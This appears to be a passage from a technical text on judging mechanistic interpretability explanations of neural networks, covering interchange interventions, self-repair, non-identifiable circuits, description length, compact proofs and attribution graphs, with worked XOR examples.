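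Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training to keep swapped states closer to natural ones. For each swap, they average natural activations in which all the variables already have the values that the swap should produce, and penalise the swapped activation for its distance from this average. In an artificial task, the penalty alone reduced a measure of the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 0.99. In the Alpaca experiment, a small penalty brought the activations closer without lowering IIA. Alignments learned with the penalty also transferred better to new classes in the artificial task.

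Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a silent unit may still become active even when the differences are smaller. The repair also requires natural examples with the right combination of values. No input to the XOR network makes OR false and AND true, because that combination is logically impossible.

### When other parts compensate

Changing one part of a network can make that part seem less important than it is if later parts make up for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another attention layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads, but it was incomplete and varied a lot. This ability was puzzling because nobody disables a model's parts in normal use.

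In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that the later parts aren't responding to damage. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the score of the right answer and a later neuron always subtracts a quarter of whatever the first one adds, so the total is 3. If we disable the first neuron, the total falls by 3, not 4. The later neuron seems to have added 1 to compensate, but it has only stopped subtracting 1.

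To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four language models judge whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the detail that made it true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for a little over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply disabling these neurons, they set them to a range of values:

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

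Here m is the mean of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value, at λ = 0 it has the same value on both statements, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value, as in an interchange intervention.

If a later part only switched on after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise at some point. If it always opposed the neuron by a fixed proportion, its contribution E would follow a straight line:

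E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is what the part contributes regardless of the neuron, and a negative γ means that it works against the neuron. Of the 81 later parts that the neurons could affect, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at λ = 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range.

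This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair in these models was present all along. A researcher could predict the result of a swap more accurately by including the opposing part in the proposed algorithm. But Ahmad and colleagues examined only parts whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. In a well-studied circuit in GPT-2, only seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same law, so the law may not explain every case.

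### Which inputs and which swaps

IIA is an average, so it depends on which inputs are included. If we leave (1, 1) out of the XOR test, AND is always 0 and all the remaining swaps match exactly. Swaps for a simpler algorithm that just returns OR would also match exactly, so the results would not show that the network does something else when both inputs are 1.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) measured how much the choice of swaps matters. It compared a network that recognises handwritten digits, which had a hidden layer of 512 units, with a compressed version that kept 256. The test swapped each unit with a fixed probability. The two networks agreed on an estimated 98.4% of tests when that probability was 0.1, but on only 55.9% when it was 0.5. The first figure measures agreement under mild changes and the second under severe ones, so neither is the compressed version's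 true accuracy. The score also depended on how the outputs were compared. In one comparison with a swap probability of 0.5, it was 0.674 when only the predicted digit had to match, and 0.578 on a measure that compared the full set of output probabilities.

Asiaee therefore wants researchers to state which inputs and swaps a score covers, and to report its uncertainty. If someone draws n swaps at random and fixes n in advance, the measured score is within

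√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 swaps and 95% confidence, this is about 0.043. The formula doesn't hold if she keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good. Asiaee gives other intervals that remain valid in that case, and the tighter of them needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simpler kind to confirm a high score.

An average can also hide a clear division between inputs that an algorithm explains and inputs it doesn't. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for this division by testing pairs of inputs. They connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted results, then search for large groups in which nearly all the inputs are connected to each other. They then train a classifier to predict a new input's group, which guards against groups that exist only in the tested sample.

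In one experiment, a language model read a list of ten people and what each had done, then answered a question such as who had filled a cup. The proposed algorithm looked up the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed the test overall, but the algorithm worked well for the first three positions and the last, and poorly for the six in between. A classifier then sorted new inputs by whether the algorithm explained them well, and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 98% in the well-explained group.

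The division can also show what an algorithm is missing. Li and colleagues trained a small model to compute "(A and B) or C" and tested a location that seemed to hold the final answer. The IIA was about 0.78, and the well-explained inputs were mostly those where "A and B" was false, so the answer was C. This suggested adding "A and B" as a separate variable. After repeating the procedure, they recovered the whole formula and ruled out "(A or C) and (B or C)", even though it always gives the same answer.

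High accuracy within a group can still be misleading. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues used a version of DAS to find where Llama 3.1 8B represents the language spoken in a city. IIA was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, but swapping the language between two cities that share it shouldn't change the answer, so a swap that did nothing would score just as well. Swaps between cities with different languages mostly failed, and the overall IIA was only 14.3%. Li and colleagues concluded that the directions they had found do not represent language in general.

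## When several explanations fit, and how much they leave out

"OR and not AND" did well when we swapped the XOR network's internal states, but describing the network as binary addition does at least as well. We said earlier that the network adds its inputs and subtracts twice any excess over 1. In binary addition, that excess is the digit to carry, so h1 holds the sum, h2 holds the carry, and the output is the digit to write down.

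We can test this arithmetic reading on the same 32 combinations of base, source and variable, swapping h1 to change the sum and h2 to change the carry. For example, giving the input (0, 0) the carry from (1, 1) should produce 0 − 2·1 = −2, and the network returns −2. All 32 swaps match exactly, whereas the logical reading matched on 30, even with its best alignment (h1 − h2 for OR and h2 for AND). If we check only whether the output is above 0.5, both readings match on all 32.

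The arithmetic reading has an unfair advantage, because the network's last step is h1 − 2·h2 and the reading just renames h1 and h2. For inputs of 0 and 1, the carry is AND and the sum is OR plus AND, so each reading can be converted into the other, and they differ only about internal states that no such input produces. The choice matters more if the inputs can be decimals, though the swap test alone gave us no reason to care about how the readings differ there. The arithmetic reading correctly predicts an output of 0.7 for (0.5, 0.2), while the logical reading doesn't apply, since OR and AND are defined only for 0 and 1.

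### Counting the explanations

Two training runs of a sparse autoencoder can produce different features, and rival translations can fit the same evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether whole explanations have the same problem. They borrowed the term "identifiability" from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data could determine its parameters uniquely. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard.

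They trained networks small enough for a computer to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. One of these networks computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. In the first search, they deleted every possible combination of units and connections and found 85 remainders, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit's units could be labeled as logic gates in about 536 ways that fitted their activations, for a total of 45,543 labelings. The second search started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network where the algorithm would pass every swap. They tried only two algorithms but found 159 perfect alignments, with at least one for each algorithm.

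As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one labelled circuit in the first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to guess whether they would allow more explanations or fewer.

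The totals make the disagreement look worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm and only place it in different units. Our own XOR network works with or without h3, so it has at least two perfect circuits, but the difference between them is trivial. A network that does the same job twice will likewise have a working circuit for each copy. The result that two different algorithms both aligned perfectly with one network is harder to dismiss. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

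### Matching any algorithm to any network

The number of explanations also depends on how freely we may redescribe the network's states. Distributed alignment search only rotates the activations before swapping part of them, but the definition of causal abstraction permits any reversible redescription, however convoluted. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this much freedom, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it, as long as five assumptions hold:

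- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can
- different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer
- at every layer, some activation would produce each possible output
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables
- the network performs the task correctly.

The XOR network shows how such a match can arise. Consider the extracted rule from earlier, "if x1 is 0, return x2; otherwise return 1 − x2", which gives the right outputs but misdescribes the procedure. Suppose we describe the hidden state with three new numbers:

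a = h3

b = h1 − h3

c = h2 − ab

On the four inputs, a equals x1, b equals x2 and c is zero. We can always convert back to the h values, because h3 = a, h1 = a + b and h2 = c + ab. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, we swap x1 by replacing a. The new state has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, which converts to h1 = 2, h2 = 1 and h3 = 1. The network returns 0, as the rule predicts. The other swaps of x1 and x2 also match, so the wrong rule scores 32 out of 32.

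The base and the source in this example differ only in h3, which has no effect on the output. The swap changes the output only because our redescription multiplies a by b and writes the product into h2, so the redescription performs the computation that the rule attributes to the network.

A linear redescription could not do this. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so a linear swap that changes x1 from 0 to 1 would always move the output in the same direction. A weighted sum can't compute XOR for the same reason.

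Sutter and colleagues found that computers can learn such matches in practice, even for networks that can't do the task. In one example of the task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm first checks the order of the names. With a flexible enough map, the algorithm reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, the match was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. With linear maps, the accuracy followed the model's ability much more closely.

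### Restricting the map or testing it on new inputs

Allowing only linear maps would rule out the false rule for the XOR network, and this restriction makes sense if a model represents the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) cites small recurrent networks that don't. They use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in a sequence. Someone who allowed only linear maps might conclude that such a network had no variable for position.

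Linear maps can also find false matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes alignments that link causally unrelated features, which together imitate the proposed variable. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map, but more flexible linear maps made these false matches more likely, so no setting avoids both errors.

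The other reply is to test the alignment on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Our redescription of the XOR network would fail similarly, because it relies on h2 equalling x1 times x2, which is true for inputs of 0 and 1. For (0.8, 0.3), the product is 0.24 but h2 is 0.1.

Geiger and colleagues think this is the right test. Philosophers have long worried that a loose enough definition of implementation would let almost any physical object implement almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted match is an implementation in a minimal sense, because it tells us how to control the network. But we rarely want to understand only the cases we have already tested. If a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and compares the two answers, we expect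 her to do the same with arrows. An algorithm is a good explanation of a network if it supports the same kind of prediction, which requires the network to sort new inputs into the algorithm's variables by itself. A map that has memorised the tested inputs gives us no reason to expect that the network will do this.

### Equivalent interpretations

Another approach is to stop looking for a unique interpretation and ask when two interpretations amount to the same thing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* counts two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To allow for near misses, it compares the two sets of implementations. If I₁ and I₂ are the sets, and d(F, G) measures how much the internal states of networks F and G differ, the distance between the interpretations is

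max{ sup over F in I₁ of inf over G in I₂ of d(F, G), sup over G in I₂ of inf over F in I₁ of d(F, G) }

For each set, we find the member farthest from the other set and measure its distance to that set. The interpretations are equivalent to within ε if the larger of these two distances is less than ε.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so the paper estimates equivalence from two models without interpreting either of them. It makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour, then checks whether a model's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other model. If the two models share an interpretation, either result should be equally likely. With one such comparison in each direction, repeated n times, and s the number of times a model was at least as close to its own variant, the score is

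1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is near 1 if the models are indistinguishable and 0 if each is always closer to its own variant.

The first experiment used six hand-written algorithms for checking whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10, with 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, scores averaged 0.73 within one family of language models and 0.92 within another, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the method is reliable, a researcher could interpret a model with 160 million parameters and apply the result to one with 2.8 billion.

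The method still depends on knowing which parts of a model don't matter, so some of the uncertainty about circuits applies to it too. It also depends on how much detail the interpretations include. If an interpretation states only the input-output function, every network with that function implements it, and a clerk who calculates the answers would be equivalent to one who looks them up.

### When the differences are harmless

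Physicists can describe the same pendulum with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different quantities but give the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people may not need a unique explanation of a network either, if they use it for prediction or control. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition, since different purposes may call for different ways of dividing it up.

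*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. The researchers studied how five language models copy a word from earlier in a text, and extracted 75 circuits using words of different frequency. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but the connections found for one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most groups gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Internal states could also be swapped between rare and common words. The tests can detect a real difference, since they did so in small transformers trained to follow two different rules.

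Any of the circuits would have been enough for someone who only wanted to know how these models copy words, but might not be enough for an auditor. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) imagined two auditors who study the same model with the same software but choose different, equally defensible settings. Mahale combined seven such choices, including how to disable a component and how to score the result, and turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was again to work out who receives something in a sentence.

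Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement, and the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers (41.1%), and the second most common to a few components in the late layers (28.5%). The scoring method was the most influential choice, but 59.4% of pairs still differed when it was held fixed. The circuits weren't interchangeable either, since their correct and incorrect answers fell on the same examples barely more often than chance would predict.

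Some of this disagreement comes from poor circuits. The smallest ones had 10 of the model's 32,491 connections and got about half the examples right. The statements were identical among circuits with 5,000 connections, and also among those with 10,000. But even when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27% of pairs differed on which layers were mainly responsible. Makou and colleagues may have reached such a different conclusion from Mahale because they kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale mostly changed the method. An auditor could therefore repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings and report only the claims that hold under all of them.

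Preferring the simplest explanation won't always resolve the disagreement. The rule "if x1 is 0, return x2; otherwise return 1 − x2" is exactly as simple as the same rule with x1 and x2 swapped. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can choose between them.

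### How short should an explanation be?

Simplicity also competes with completeness. One way to weigh them is description length, which we met earlier as a score for probes. The score of an explanation E is the number of bits needed to write it down plus the number needed to correct its mistakes about the model's answers D:

L(E) + L(D | E)

If an explanation predicts yes-or-no answers and is wrong a fraction p of the time, correcting its errors takes about −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per answer. Suppose a short explanation takes 1,000 bits and is wrong 1% of the time, while a long one takes 50,000 bits and is wrong 0.1% of the time.

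| Explanation | Total for 100,000 answers | Total for 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short: 1,000 bits, 1% wrong | 9,100 bits | 81,800 bits |
| Long: 50,000 bits, 0.1% wrong | 51,100 bits | 61,400 bits |

The short explanation scores better on the smaller set of answers and the long one scores better on the larger set, so we can't use the score to choose between them until we decide how much behaviour we want to explain. The score also gives every mistake the same weight. If the 1% includes every case in which the model does something dangerous, an auditor should prefer the long explanation for either set.

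A shorter explanation isn't always easier to understand. In a LessWrong post on interpretability, Nina gives the example of JavaScript code that a tool has shortened by removing its helpful names and spacing. She argues that a good explanation should also be modular, like well-written code. She describes compression as keeping the signals we care about and discarding the rest as noise. She thinks we have a good idea of which signals those are, though one commenter doubted this.

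### Proofs based on an explanation

A more demanding test is to use the explanation to prove something about the model. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation was that the head attends most to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the largest number is 40 and the other three are 30, the 40 receives almost all the attention, but if the others are 39, it receives only a little over half.

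The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, which requires no understanding of the model. The explanation allows shortcuts. For example, the order of the numbers hardly matters, so a proof can examine combinations of at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assume the worst-case order. The table shows averages for the 151 models.

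| Proof | Calculations needed | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the model's division into attention and copying, and mostly ignore order | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The models are right 99.92% of the time, but the guaranteed accuracy falls as the proof gets shorter, because a shorter proof must allow for the worst possible damage from everything it leaves out. The leftover parts of a network look like noise, and in practice they rarely all push towards the same mistake, but ruling that out requires examining them. Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases build up quickly from one component to the next, which is a serious obstacle to proving similar guarantees for large models.

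The missing 30 percentage points therefore measure what the short proof leaves open, not how often the explanation is wrong. The size of the gap also depends on the mathematical method used in the proof. For a proof using another simplification of the attention step, two ways of bounding the error from the leftover parts took about the same number of calculations, but one guaranteed 67.5% and the other 28.4%. A weak guarantee may mean that the explanation is incomplete or that nobody has found a good way to use it.

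Even so, such proofs can help choose between rival explanations. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, the method works for any causal explanation, however the researcher found it, and favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare interpretations of networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a solid. The paper's own interpretation led to better guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier interpretations did.

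Trying to write a proof can also expose a gap in an explanation. The well-known account of how a small transformer does modular addition left out how the MLP produced the values that the algorithm needed. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) filled in this step and supported it with a formal proof. All these results concern tasks with exact right answers, and it is much less clear what we would try to prove about a model that writes essays.

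### Attribution graphs and their error terms

Researchers who study large language models usually accept explanations that cover one prompt at a time. In *Circuit Tracing* (Anthropic, 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs. Each graph shows which features influenced which others on the way to a particular output. To build one, they first train a substitute for the model's MLPs that computes similar results with features that are mostly inactive. The resulting "replacement model" has parts that are easier to label than neurons. Their best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only about half the time.

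To explain one prompt, they therefore add error terms for whatever the features did not reproduce at each layer and position. They also fix the attention patterns at the values they had on that prompt. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original, and the influence of one feature on another equals the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. The contributions to each feature add up, so a researcher can trace the output back through the graph.

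The substitute matches the original exactly because the error terms add back the difference between them, so the match doesn't show that the explanation is complete. The error terms have no labels and differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a feature receives contributions of 6 from other features and 2 from error terms. The graph then explains three quarters of the feature's input, and hiding the error terms to make the graph readable hides the other quarter. The graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one word and not another, since the attention patterns are fixed in advance.

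In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The published examples are mostly successes, so they don't show how likely the method is to explain a new prompt.

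The parts that an attribution graph highlights may not be the only ones that could play the same role. Goodfire used such a graph to find 18 neurons in a model that answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing them made it answer "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons did not. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change requires, using three smaller models and similar two-step questions. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the activations they had on a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step, such as "Simba". This made the models favour the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

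Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference. This happened mostly when the model was not very confident initially, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the results. One such subset is enough for an engineer who wants to change the answer, but finding everything in the model that could change it would also require looking beyond the 12 neurons.
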